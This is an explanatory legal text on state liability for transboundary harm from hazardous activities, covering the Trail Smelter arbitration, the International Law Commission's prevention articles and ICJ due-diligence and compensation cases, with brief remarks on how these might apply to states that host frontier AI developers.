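# State liability for transboundary harm from hazardous activities

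## Basic concepts of state liability for harm abroad

State liability for transboundary harm is the part of international law that determines when a state must pay for damage that a dangerous activity on its territory causes to people, property or the environment in another state. The activity may be smelting metal, running a nuclear reactor, making chemicals or launching a rocket. The "state of origin" is the state on whose territory, or under whose control, the activity takes place.

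The problem behind this law is that some of the people endangered by an activity may live across a border from those who decide whether and how it is carried out. If a chemical works poisons people in its own country, they at least had a vote on the safety rules, and some of them probably earned wages there. People across the border had no say in the activity or its safety rules, and the works pays its taxes to another state.

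In a hypothetical case, a company stores solvent in tanks beside a river, just upstream of a border. A tank splits, and in the next state a town shuts its waterworks for a month, fish farms lose their stock and several hundred people fall ill. The losses total $100 million, but the company's assets and insurance total only $30 million. The company is therefore judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay all the damages it owes. The question is who pays the remaining $70 million.

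### Three routes to payment

Who pays for transboundary harm, and why, depends on the legal route that the victims or their government take. Under state responsibility, the state where the activity took place pays because it breached an obligation to the state that was harmed. Under international liability, it pays even though the activity was lawful and it breached no obligation. Under civil liability, the victims instead sue the operator, the company in control of the hazardous activity when the accident happens.

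"Responsibility" and "liability" are near-synonyms in ordinary English. The distinction between them in international law owes much to how the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, divided its work. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) describes how the Commission, which had been working on state responsibility since 1955, came to treat responsibility as the consequence of wrongful conduct. This did not cover a state that takes every care and still causes significant harm in a neighbouring state. Roberto Ago, who structured the responsibility project, thought that lawful but risky activities such as spaceflight and nuclear power needed rules on an entirely different basis, and in 1978 the Commission put them on its agenda as a separate topic.

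### When a state has done wrong

The main text on state responsibility is the 59 Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission finished in 2001. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006) reprints the resolution in which the UN General Assembly took note of the Articles, commended them to governments and left their formal adoption for later. The Articles are not a treaty, but some of their central rules bind states as customary law.

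Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission (2007) explained in its commentary that neither intent to harm nor damage is a general requirement, since both depend on the obligation in question. A state cannot plead that its own law allowed what it did. The Articles govern what follows once a state has broken a rule, but the rule itself, such as a duty about rivers or tanks, must come from a treaty or custom.

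For hazardous activities, the rule at issue is usually due diligence, the duty to take the care that can be expected of a state to prevent significant harm abroad. Lawyers commonly trace it to the Trail Smelter award, which concerned Canadian fumes that damaged land in the United States. Because the duty concerns conduct rather than result, a state can meet it even if an accident happens. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention express this as a duty to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or at least to minimise the risk. The articles cover activities with a high probability of causing significant harm or a low probability of causing disastrous harm. They do not define "significant", which is usually taken to mean more than detectable but not necessarily serious. For example, a month without tap water would qualify, but a trace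 of solvent in a river that only a laboratory can find would not.

Attribution of conduct is the harder condition for the town to meet. International law attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, from ministries down to local officials, and of bodies that exercise governmental authority. It attributes the conduct of private persons to the state only in special cases, chiefly when they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). According to the International Law Commission, the law could in theory attribute everything a state's citizens and companies do to the state, but does not, partly to confine responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

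That last test is hard to meet. In Nicaragua's case against the United States in the 1980s, the International Court of Justice found that heavy American subsidies to the contra rebels were not enough to make the rebels' abuses American conduct. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. Even owning a company does not by itself make the company's conduct the state's. The government must have used its ownership to bring about the particular result, or the company must have been exercising public powers.

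The careless storage of solvent is the company's conduct, but the upstream state may also have done wrong, because omissions count as conduct. When militant students seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was not at first responsible for the seizure itself, but it was responsible for failing to protect the building. Inspectors who saw the corroded tank and did nothing put the upstream state in a similar position. They are organs of the state, and their failure to act may breach its duty of due diligence.

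### What the responsible state owes

A state that has committed a wrongful act must make full reparation for the injury, material or moral, that the act caused (Article 31). The standard comes from a judgment of 1928 about a factory at Chorzów in Poland, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal ...". Articles 34 to 37 provide three forms for it, which a state may have to combine:

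- Restitution restores the situation that existed before the act. It drops out where it is materially impossible, or where the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of having restitution instead of money.
- Compensation covers any remaining damage that one can assess financially, including lost profits if the claimant can establish them. Its purpose is to make good a loss, never to punish.
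- Satisfaction is for injuries that money does not measure, such as an affront to the state. It may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology.

Nobody can restore the dead fish, so the dispute would be about compensation. This covers medical bills, lost earnings, clean-up costs, and pain and suffering. A fish farm with years of accounts has a fair claim to lost profits, but one that opened last spring might get none, since tribunals have refused lost profits to new businesses without a record of earnings. Damage to the river that is hard to price is still compensable in principle. The loss to a hotel two valleys away whose guests cancelled may be too remote. Tribunals have decided remoteness by asking whether the loss was direct, or foreseeable, or proximate, and the Commission declined to choose one test. If the town ignored the alarm and kept pumping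 river water, it cannot recover compensation for damage it could have avoided.

The commentary suggests that the upstream state would have to pay for all the damage, even though the company's tank caused it and the inspectors only failed to prevent it. In the Corfu Channel case, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Albania had not laid the mines, but it knew or must have known of them and gave no warning, and the International Court awarded Britain its full claim of about £844,000. The International Law Commission considered the case for full compensation even stronger where the other cause is a private party, unless an identifiable part of the injury can be separated from the state's conduct. On that view, the upstream state would owe up to $100 million for its inspectors' carelessness.

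Most of the loss in the example falls on private people, who cannot ordinarily take a foreign state to an international court over a polluted river. Their government must take up the claim for them, which lawyers call espousal. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in 1915, the United States took up the claims of American families against Germany. The umpire, Edwin Parker, decided to value each death by adding what the dead person would probably have contributed to the claimant, the money value of the care or education the person would have given, and a reasonable sum for the claimant's mental suffering, then reducing the total to its present cash value. For a government to espouse a claim, the victims must have the right nationality and, where the rule on local remedies applies, must first have tried the courts of the state they accuse. They also depend on their government,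 which can waive the claim.

Governments often settle claims through ex gratia payments, which a state makes without admitting legal liability. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million on this basis to the injured and to the families of the dead. Some of the best-known payments for transboundary harm are also ex gratia. Such payments help victims, but they are weak evidence of what the law requires.

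### Payment without a breach

Suppose instead that the inspectors did their work well and the tank split along a flaw that no reasonable inspection would have found. The town would then recover nothing under state responsibility, but a rule of international liability would still require the upstream state to pay the $100 million, because the harm came from an activity on its territory.

Few rules make a state liable for harm abroad without proof of fault. The clearest is in the 1972 Liability Convention, under which a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable (liable without fault and with almost no defences) for damage it causes on the ground. No comparable treaty makes a state pay for damage from a burst chemical tank.

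The Commission sought a more general rule but could not agree on one. Julio Barbosa, its rapporteur on liability from 1985 to 1996, at first proposed that the state of origin itself should be strictly liable. Pemmaraju reports the objection that the activities were lawful, which is odd because lawful activities had been the whole subject since 1978. The real worry was probably that governments would have to pay for harm caused by businesses they did not run. Developing countries had the related concern that a state might have no effective control over the risks a foreign multinational managed on its soil, and no way to learn of them. In his reports of 1994 and 1996, Barbosa divided liability between the state, which would be liable for a failure of due diligence, and the operator, which would be liable for the harm without proof of fault.

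Where a duty to compensate for lawful conduct exists, it is an international obligation like any other. A state that refuses to pay compensation it owes commits a breach, and the law of state responsibility applies to that refusal.

### Suing the operator

Under civil liability, the townspeople can sue the company without a dispute between governments, either in their own courts or in those of the upstream state. Under Article 15 of the prevention articles, the upstream state must not deny them access to its courts because they are foreigners or because the injury happened abroad, unless the two states have agreed otherwise. In an ordinary negligence suit, they would have to prove that the company was careless. Many laws and treaties on hazardous activities remove this requirement by imposing strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault, usually with some defences and often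 with a cap on total compensation.

Strict liability often comes with channelling, a rule that directs all claims to one party, normally the operator. Under treaties on nuclear accidents, for example, if a reactor fails because a supplier delivered a faulty valve, the victims claim against the company that runs the reactor, not the supplier. Victims have only one defendant to find, and the operator knows in advance that it must insure. However, victims can recover only what that one party can pay.

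In the example, the town can recover only $30 million from the company, even if the company loses on every point in court. The Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss nonetheless focus mainly on the operator. The town would have to seek the other $70 million from the upstream state. If that state's inspectors were careless, the downstream government can espouse the unpaid claims. Otherwise, unless a treaty imposes international liability, the townspeople bear the loss.

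### Harm done and danger imposed

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and an AI host state is the state of origin of such a company. The question of whether AI host states owe money to people in other states partly resembles the spill, since an AI system contributes to damage abroad and the people who suffered it want compensation. The three routes are therefore the place to start, although it is uncertain how well they fit. For instance, the prevention articles cover only activities that threaten harm "through their physical consequences", and it is debatable how much of what software does falls under that phrase.

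The rest of the question concerns people who have not yet suffered any loss. Suppose the corroded tank stands above the town for twenty years without splitting, while inspectors ignore it, and is then taken down. Whether the upstream state has breached its duty depends on how that duty is read. The International Law Commission accepted that a state can breach some obligations by failing to take precautions, even if no harm occurs. Yet under Article 14, a state that must prevent a given event is in breach only if the event occurs. Robert Quentin-Baxter, Barbosa's predecessor as rapporteur on liability, proposed that failing to take the required preventive steps should not in itself give anyone a right of action. Barbosa dropped that clause but would still have allowed redress only where the failure led to harm.

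Even a clear breach would yield little money. The town could perhaps recover reasonable spending on protecting itself, such as on a second water supply, since states have recovered preventive costs where a wrongful act only threatened pollution. For an injury with no financial loss, the normal remedy is satisfaction. In 1990, arbitrators found that France had injured New Zealand's dignity and prestige by breaking an agreement about two French agents involved in sinking the ship *Rainbow Warrior*. They declined to award compensation. Instead, they made formal declarations and recommended that France put $2 million into a fund for friendly relations between the two peoples.

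None of this provides compensation for the exposure itself, the twenty years of living below the tank. A claim that AI host states should pay people abroad for the danger alone would therefore need a new agreement between states or a moral argument that existing law does not supply.

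## The Trail Smelter arbitration

Lawyers trace the duty to prevent harm abroad to a case about a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the border with Washington State. A Canadian company, Consolidated Mining and Smelting, had owned the smelter since 1906 and made it one of the largest on the continent. Roasting lead and zinc ores releases their sulphur as sulphur dioxide, a gas that injures plants. The smelter stood in a gorge of the Columbia River, which flows south into Washington. The arbitrators' two awards, published together as *Trail smelter case* (1941) in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards, state that the sulphur leaving the stacks rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930.

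J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage, and paid settlements to individual farmers for about two years. In 1928 local people formed a Citizens' Protective Association, whose members could not settle without the consent of its directors, and the settlements stopped.

The farmers needed their government's help because they could hardly sue the company themselves. Courts in British Columbia followed an English rule against hearing claims for damage to foreign land, and courts in Washington had no ready way of bringing a Canadian company before them. Northport, the nearest American town of any size, had once had its own smelter, which landowners had sued in the county courts. That smelter had also bought the right to send smoke over their land, but some people argued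 that Washington law barred a foreign company from buying such rights. The arbitrators left that point undecided.

### The 1931 report and the 1935 Convention

In 1928 the two governments referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, which they had created under a 1909 treaty on boundary waters. The Commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931) put all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. The Commission wanted the money held in trust for those harmed and divided by an administrator whose decisions could not be appealed. It allowed nothing for the lost trade of Northport's businesses, the lost income of its professional men or the county's lost taxes, all of which it considered "too remote and indefinite".

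To limit future damage, the Commission relied mainly on engineering. The company was building plants to turn its waste sulphur into acid, at a cost of more than $10 million, and the Commission recommended that it continue until the fumes did no damage in the United States. The company would not have to cut emissions further to prevent occasional damage from unusual weather, but it would have to pay for that damage.

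The United States rejected this exception, and in 1933 it complained that damage was still occurring. The two governments signed a convention in April 1935. Canada agreed to "cause to be paid" the $350,000 for all damage before 1932, wording that does not specify who would provide the money. A tribunal made up of an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman would decide whether the smelter had caused damage since then, what indemnity was due, whether it had to stop causing damage, and how it should operate. The arbitrators were to apply American law on such questions as well as international law, and to consider the governments' desire for "a solution just to all parties concerned". The governments had settled before the arbitrators met that Canada had to pay for proven damage, so the tribunal was not asked to decide that question.

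### How the tribunal valued the damage

The United States claimed $1,849,156 for damage since the start of 1932, plus $250,855 in interest, a total of about $2.1 million. It said the fumes had damaged more than 140,000 acres. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for the period up to October 1937, less than 4 per cent of that total.

| Claim | Award | Tribunal's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, and uncleared land without timber | $62,000 | Fumes had reduced crops and rental values |
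| Timberland | $16,000 | Fumes had killed or weakened trees |
| Livestock | None | No proof of harm to animals, milk or wool beyond the loss of feed |
| Property in Northport | None | No proof of damage |
| Business losses | None | Too indirect and remote, and the cause was unproven |
| Injury to sovereignty | None | The sum consisted of investigation costs, which the Convention did not cover |
| Interest on the $350,000 | None | Canada had paid within the agreed time |

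The tribunal first had to decide what damage the fumes had caused. American experts blamed sulphur dioxide for most of the dead trees, while Canadian experts blamed insects, drought, fire and bad logging. Witnesses on both sides assumed that surface winds carried the gas down the valley, but automatic recorders had detected it at points many miles apart at almost the same moment, which surface winds could not explain. The arbitrators concluded that the gas travelled in a higher air current and came down when the morning sun warmed the ground. They also found that its concentration fell steeply until about six miles beyond the border, which helped them mark out the area of probable damage.

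The tribunal measured damage to farmland by the reduction in the value of its use, which was roughly the difference between the crop a field produced and the crop it would have produced in clean air. It estimated the latter from fumigation records, weather data and census yields inside and outside the affected area. To allow for farms whose owners had given up, it added an estimate of the land that farmers would have sown but for the fumes. It also allowed something extra for about forty farms near the border because of their exposed position. Where the soil had turned acid, the tribunal took into account that treatment could cure it.

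Timber was harder to value because neither government had surveyed the forest at the start of 1932. The tribunal started with a 1927–28 survey by a forester who later gave evidence for Canada, and subtracted its own estimate of what fire, insects and fumes had destroyed between the survey and 1932. It refused to award damages for the seedlings that trees killed in 1931 might have produced, because it considered that loss too speculative.

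Estimating the losses involved a good deal of guesswork, which the arbitrators accepted. They relied on a United States Supreme Court decision that a wrongdoer should not escape payment merely because nobody can calculate the loss exactly. This latitude applied only to the size of a loss. The United States still had to prove that a loss existed and what had caused it, and much of its claim failed on those points. The claim for Northport's shopkeepers would have failed even with better evidence, because the tribunal held that trade lost because the farmers were poorer was too remote for compensation.

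The tribunal could work from statistics more easily because it was not judging the claims of individual farmers. The United States had presented a single claim for damage to its territory rather than espousing private claims in the ordinary sense, and private losses served only to measure what Canada owed.

Under its claim for injury to sovereignty, the United States listed only the cost of investigating the fumes. The tribunal refused to award this cost in 1938 and again in 1941. It counted the cost of repairing an injury as part of the damage, but treated the cost of finding out whether there was an injury as an expense of bringing the case. It did not decide whether a state could ever be compensated for an injury to its sovereignty. The investigations up to June 1936 alone had cost $89,655, more than the tribunal awarded the United States. If the rule applies generally, a state whose people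 suffer harm that is hard to trace may have to spend more on proof than it can recover.

### The 1941 principle

The second award, in the same volume of the Reports of International Arbitral Awards, dates from March 1941. The United States had asked for another $34,807 for damage since October 1937. The tribunal reviewed the recorded fumigations and found no proof that any had injured crops or trees. It then had to decide whether the smelter must refrain from causing damage in future.

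The arbitrators knew of no international decision on air pollution, or on water pollution, which they considered the nearest analogy. They turned instead to disputes between American states, such as Georgia's suit against copper smelters across the border in Tennessee. From these they drew the principle that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory or to people or property there. This principle, which made the case famous, applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

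Both limits came from suits in which one American state asked the Supreme Court to order another to stop polluting, and the Court was wary of giving such orders. The limits suit claims for money less well, and the tribunal did not fully adopt them. It required the smelter to refrain from causing any fume damage for which a private person could recover in an American court, even if the damage was not serious.

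The principle also concerns injury rather than danger. The arbitrators cited a Swiss case in which one canton objected to a shooting range in a neighboring canton. The court held that the complaining canton could demand precautions but not the removal of all danger.

### The operating regime

The tribunal let the smelter keep operating but capped the sulphur its roasting plants could release each hour. It based the cap on a study of the valley's air that two scientists had carried out over about two and a half years after the first award, at Canada's expense, using balloons, aircraft and some instruments of their own design. The cap ranged from zero to eleven tons, depending on the season, time of day, wind and turbulence. If a recorder between the smelter and the border showed 0.3 parts per million for forty minutes in the growing season while the wind was unfavourable, the company had to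 cut emissions by four tons an hour, or stop them if the air was too still. Rain or snow brought a further restriction as a precaution. After 1942, either government could ask for changes, and a commission of scientists would decide if the other refused.

The United States had proposed a different system, in which a fixed sum would be due whenever the gas exceeded a certain concentration for a certain time, even without proof that any plants had died. The tribunal rejected this system because it would "unduly and unnecessarily hamper" the smelter.

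The award provided for indemnity for damage whether or not the company had obeyed the rules. The United States could also recover up to $7,500 a year for investigators, but only for years in which damage had occurred, and never more than the indemnity. Both payments depended on the two governments first arranging to deal with such claims.

### Did the case establish strict liability?

Lawyers often cite Trail Smelter as a case of strict state liability, and there is some basis for this. The arbitrators did not ask whether Canada or the company had been careless, and they provided for indemnity even if the smelter complied with every rule they set.

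Canada had already agreed in the Convention to pay the $350,000 and to carry out whatever the tribunal decided about later damage. The arbitrators wrote in 1938 that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage, which suggests that they were applying an agreement between the two governments rather than a general rule about lawful activities. The smelter's emissions were also continuous, and both governments had known about them for years, unlike an accident that happens despite every care. The tribunal never had to consider whether Canada would have owed anything for a sudden and unforeseeable release.

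The wording of the 1941 award also fits state responsibility better, because a state that has no "right" to permit injurious fumes acts wrongfully when it permits them. The tribunal held Canada responsible for "the conduct of the Trail Smelter" but gave little explanation of why a private company's conduct was attributable to Canada. Under the International Law Commission's later rules on attribution, it normally would not be. Today the award is easier to read as holding Canada responsible for its own failure to control a polluter it knew about.

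Critics have doubted whether the case deserves its place in the textbooks. Karin Mickelson argued in *Rereading Trail Smelter* (1993) that the usual accounts simplify the decision and neglect its context. Rebecca Bratspies and Russell Miller edited a volume on the case, *Transboundary Harm in International Law* (2006), whose contributors consider its relevance to matters as distant as drug trafficking and internet torts. In the same volume, Jaye Ellis asked whether international law had outgrown it. Her doubt has some force, because a claim between two neighbours about one smelter is a poor model for pollution with many sources and victims. The borrowing from American law is another weakness, because the Supreme Court decides disputes between states that, unlike independent countries, have joined a federation and accepted its authority.

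The tribunal, however, used the American cases only as a guide, where no contrary international rule existed, and found that they agreed with what writers and earlier arbitrators had said about a state's duty to protect other states. Canada did not dispute the general principle. The arbitrators also stated that Canada had a duty to control the smelter "apart from the undertakings in the Convention", which is hard to reconcile with the view that they merely applied a contract. More importantly, the International Court of Justice has since repeatedly affirmed a duty to prevent transboundary harm. The case is therefore respectable authority for a duty to restrain serious, known pollution, but weak authority for making a state pay when it has done nothing wrong.

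### The river and the American courts

In the 1930s the United States also complained that slag, the solid waste from smelting, was entering the Columbia River from Trail, but it produced no evidence of damage, and the tribunal made no finding. In 2004 two members of the Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation sued Teck Cominco, the smelter's later owner, over the slag under the American statute on cleaning up hazardous substances. The State of Washington and the tribes later joined the suit. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, let the case proceed in 2006 because the slag was leaching metals inside the United States, even though the company had dumped it in Canada. In 2016 the court held that the provision the plaintiffs relied on did not cover metals that had drifted through the air from the smelter's stacks.

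Between 1930 and 1995, the smelter discharged almost 10 million tons of slag containing about 255,000 tons of zinc and 7,300 tons of lead into the river, according to Judge Gould in *Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation v. Teck Cominco Metals Ltd* (2025). The trial court found Teck liable and awarded the tribes about $8.6 million, mostly for investigating the pollution and for lawyers' fees. The arbitrators had refused to award the United States these kinds of costs. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in 2018, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review it in *Teck Metals Ltd. v. Confederated Tribes of Colville Reservation* (2019).

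The remaining dispute is over damage to the river's fish and to the organisms in its sediment. The tribes want compensation for the years when their members could not use the river as they otherwise would have, including for cultural purposes. The trial judge dismissed this claim, ruling that the statute covers natural resources, not cultural ones. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling and sent the claim to trial, holding that people can recover for the lost use of a natural resource even when the use is partly cultural. It refused to rehear the case in early 2026. Mealey's, in *9th Circuit Won't Revisit Revival Of CERCLA Claims Against Smelter Operator* (2026), put the claims at more than half a billion dollars.

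Teck then asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. In August 2026 the Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation opposed the request in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026), and the Province of British Columbia supported the company in its *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026). Neither the province nor Canada is a defendant, so anything the tribes recover at trial will come from Teck.

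## Paying for a failure of due diligence

Canada paid for the damage from the Trail smelter because it had agreed to. Where no treaty or other agreement settles the matter, a state has to pay for harm abroad from a hazardous activity only if it failed to take appropriate care and that failure caused the harm.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention give the most detailed account of appropriate care. The UN General Assembly took note of them, as Pemmaraju recounts, but they are not a treaty. The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles matter largely because the International Court of Justice has treated some of the steps they describe as duties that bind every state.

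### From risk to permission

Suppose that the solvent company in the earlier example has not yet built its tanks. The upstream state must first find out whether they would be dangerous. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) defined risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so officials who never considered the tanks cannot plead ignorance. Harm that no such observer could have foreseen does not count as a risk, even if it later happens. The duty to look for risks continues, since a safe reservoir may become dangerous after an earthquake, and the articles then apply to it.

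Under Article 6, the company needs the state's permission before it builds the tanks and again before any major change, such as added capacity. Existing plants need permission too, although the state may give them time to get it. If the company breaks the conditions, the state must act and, if necessary, withdraw the permission.

The state must base its decision on an assessment of the harm the tanks could do abroad (Article 7). The company would normally prepare the assessment, but the state is expected to have an authority evaluate it and to accept responsibility for the conclusions. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the downstream state, send it the technical information, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding (Article 8). The notifying state may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, but must still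 share as much as it can. A downstream state that learns of the tanks in some other way can ask for notification if it documents its reasons for concern.

Either state can then call for consultations on how to prevent the harm (Article 9). They must look for a solution that strikes an "equitable balance of interests", and Article 10 lists factors to weigh:

- how great the risk is, and whether anyone can prevent or repair the harm, including harm to the environment
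- how much the activity benefits the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to the other state
- what prevention would cost, and how much each state is willing to contribute
- whether the activity would remain viable at that cost, and whether the company could move it or replace it with something safer
- what standards the downstream state applies to similar activities of its own, and what standards are usual elsewhere

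The Commission did not rank these factors. It also did not give the downstream state a veto, because the activities are lawful and usually matter to the economy of the state of origin. The downstream state will have had a warning and a hearing, but if the talks fail, the upstream state may still approve the tanks, provided that it takes its neighbour's interests into account.

Some governments asked whether balancing the states' interests diluted the duty of due diligence. According to the International Law Commission, its rapporteur replied that balancing only defined the duty in a way both states could accept, without weakening it. That is hard to reconcile with the commentary on Article 10, which advises that prevention should not cost so much that the activity stops being viable. Taken literally, this advice would favour a company that could not afford to operate safely over the people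 it endangered.

### Harm through "physical consequences"

To keep the subject manageable, the International Law Commission limited the scope of the articles in Article 1, excluding harm from monetary, social and economic policy. For example, the articles do not apply if a central bank raises interest rates and factories close in a neighbouring country, however foreseeable the closures were.

The harm must follow from the physical nature of the activity, by what the commentary calls "a natural law", and not from an intervening policy decision. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion, which comes from the properties of the explosives, but not the risk that a government will use the weapons in a war. This leaves doubt about whether the articles cover activities whose harm depends on what other people do with the product, such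 as AI development.

### How much care is enough

The Commission described the required care as that of "a good Government", meaning one with adequate laws and enough resources to monitor dangerous activities. When a private company runs the activity, the state must regulate it and enforce the rules, but does not have to manage it. More dangerous activities require more care, and those that could cause a rare but grave accident require much stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement. The required care also changes as knowledge improves, so an inspection routine that was adequate twenty years ago may not be now.

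A state cannot meet the standard simply by enforcing its existing laws. The Commission traced this point to the *Alabama* arbitration of the 1870s, which concerned Britain's failure to stop the building of warships for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that this overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

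States rarely admit that they failed to exercise due diligence. But according to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government admitted this about its regulation of the pharmaceutical industry after a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel sent poisons into the Rhine in 1986.

The Commission also expected more of rich states than of poor ones, although every state owes at least minimal vigilance. The lower standard is fairer to a government that cannot afford many inspectors than to people across the border, who may recover less because the state that endangered them is poor.

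### What the courts have added

In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice required Albania to pay for harm caused by mines it had not laid. The Court based Albania's responsibility on its knowledge of the minefield, not merely on its control of the waters. Direct proof of what a foreign government knew is hard to get, and the Court was willing to rely on indirect evidence. According to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, the Court found that nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government's knowledge.

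The Court said Albania had breached a duty not to allow its territory "knowingly" to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. This duty is narrower than the one in the prevention articles in that it requires knowledge, whereas under the articles it is enough that the state ought to have known. But it also covers harm that does not result from an activity's physical consequences, so the limit in Article 1 does not necessarily apply to every duty a state has to protect its neighbours.

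*Pulp Mills* made impact assessment part of due diligence. In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina (Payne, 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). The Court held that a state has not shown due diligence if it plans works that could harm the river or its water without assessing their effects. The state must also send the assessment to the other state before authorising the works, which Uruguay had not done. However, International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute* emphasises that the Court left the content of the assessment to each state's own law. A government could therefore satisfy much of the duty with a fairly weak study.

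In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate but not its substantive duties to protect the environment. It found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence over the pollution (quoted in Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). This meant that Argentina had to prove carelessness. The Commission's draft commentary of June 2001 had put the heavier burden of proof on the state of origin, which would have suited victims better.

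In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, gave an advisory opinion on states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. It confirmed that such a state must do its best to make the company comply with the rules but does not guarantee the result. The standard of care rises with risk, so it is higher for exploring the seabed, which is generally more dangerous than prospecting, and higher still for mining. The Chamber was stricter than the Commission about states with limited capacity. It held rich and poor sponsors to the same general duties because companies might otherwise register in whichever country had the weakest rules, although precautions could vary with a state's means.

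In December 2015, the Court clarified the order of the steps in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. A state must find out whether a planned activity carries a risk of significant harm abroad. If it does, the state must carry out an impact assessment, and if the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult its neighbour. Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River did not carry such a risk, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out an impact assessment. Costa Rica's road along the river did, and Costa Rica breached its duty by building it without a proper assessment. Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused significant harm, so it received a declaration of the breach but no compensation. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court applied the duty of due diligence to greenhouse gases.

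### What Nicaragua had to pay

In the other case, Nicaragua had to pay. From 2010 it had sent troops into about three square kilometres of disputed wetland at the mouth of the San Juan and dug three channels there. The International Court of Justice's 2015 judgment in *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* awarded the land to Costa Rica and entitled it to compensation for material damage. Nicaragua was responsible because its own forces had breached Costa Rica's sovereignty, not because it had failed to supervise someone else. The case is nevertheless the best guide to what a state might recover for a failure of due diligence, because the same principles of compensation apply and it led to the Court's first ruling on a claim for compensation for environmental damage.

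Costa Rica and Nicaragua had a year to agree on compensation and failed. Costa Rica then claimed about $6.7 million plus interest, while Nicaragua argued that it owed at most $188,504. The International Court of Justice awarded Costa Rica $378,890.59, including interest, in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018). Without interest, the award was about 5 per cent of the claim.

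| Head of damage | Costa Rica's initial claim | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Lost environmental goods and services | $2,823,112 | $120,000 |
| Restoring the wetland, including replacement soil | $57,634 | $2,708 |
| Monitoring, October 2010 to April 2011 | $80,926 | $21,647 |
| Monitoring after Nicaragua's troops withdrew | $3,551,434 | $28,970 |
| Building and checking a dyke across one channel | $195,671 | $185,415 |
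| Interest before judgment | $522,733 | $20,150 |

The Court held that damage to the environment is compensable "in and of itself", in addition to the injured state's response costs. The arbitrators in *Trail Smelter* had measured damage mainly by lost crops and timber. Nicaragua had cleared 6.19 hectares of vegetation and removed nearly 300 trees. This wetland had no farms, but it provided goods and services such as absorbing carbon and sheltering wildlife.

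Costa Rica put a price on each service, drawing many of its figures from studies of wetlands elsewhere, and assumed that recovery would take fifty years. Nicaragua pointed to odd results, such as counting the value of all the carbon stored in a hectare as a new loss every year, although the carbon could escape only once. Nicaragua instead calculated the cost of protecting a similar area until this one recovered. Costa Rica paid its landowners $309 a hectare each year to conserve habitat, which comes to about $1,900 a year for 6.19 hectares. Nicaragua added up these payments over twenty to thirty years, discounting later ones, and arrived at between $27,034 and $34,987.

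The Court rejected both valuations. It did not accept a single recovery period of fifty years, because there was no clear evidence of the wetland's condition before the digging and different parts of an ecosystem recover at different speeds. It also said that the conservation payments reflected what landowners gave up by not using their land, which may differ from what a protected wetland is worth.

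Nicaragua had also offered a corrected version of Costa Rica's calculation, with a total of $84,296. The Court thought this too low because the calculation undervalued wildlife habitat, counted the loss of other raw materials, such as fibre, for only one year, and left out the carbon that the lost vegetation would have absorbed in future. The Court raised the sum to $120,000 as an overall assessment but did not show how it reached that figure. It justified the approximation with the American precedent on uncertain losses that the *Trail Smelter* arbitrators had used.

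The Court was much stricter about expenses. Costa Rica had to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between each cost and Nicaragua's wrongful acts. The Court rejected its largest item, nearly $3.1 million for staffing two police posts, because the posts provided general border security. It also refused to compensate regular salaries, which Costa Rica would have paid anyway. Costa Rica had bought satellite images of a much larger area than it needed, so the Court allowed only 30 square kilometres per invoice, at $28 per square kilometre. The Court also found that Costa Rica had billed 11.6 hours for a flight that lasted 4.6 hours.

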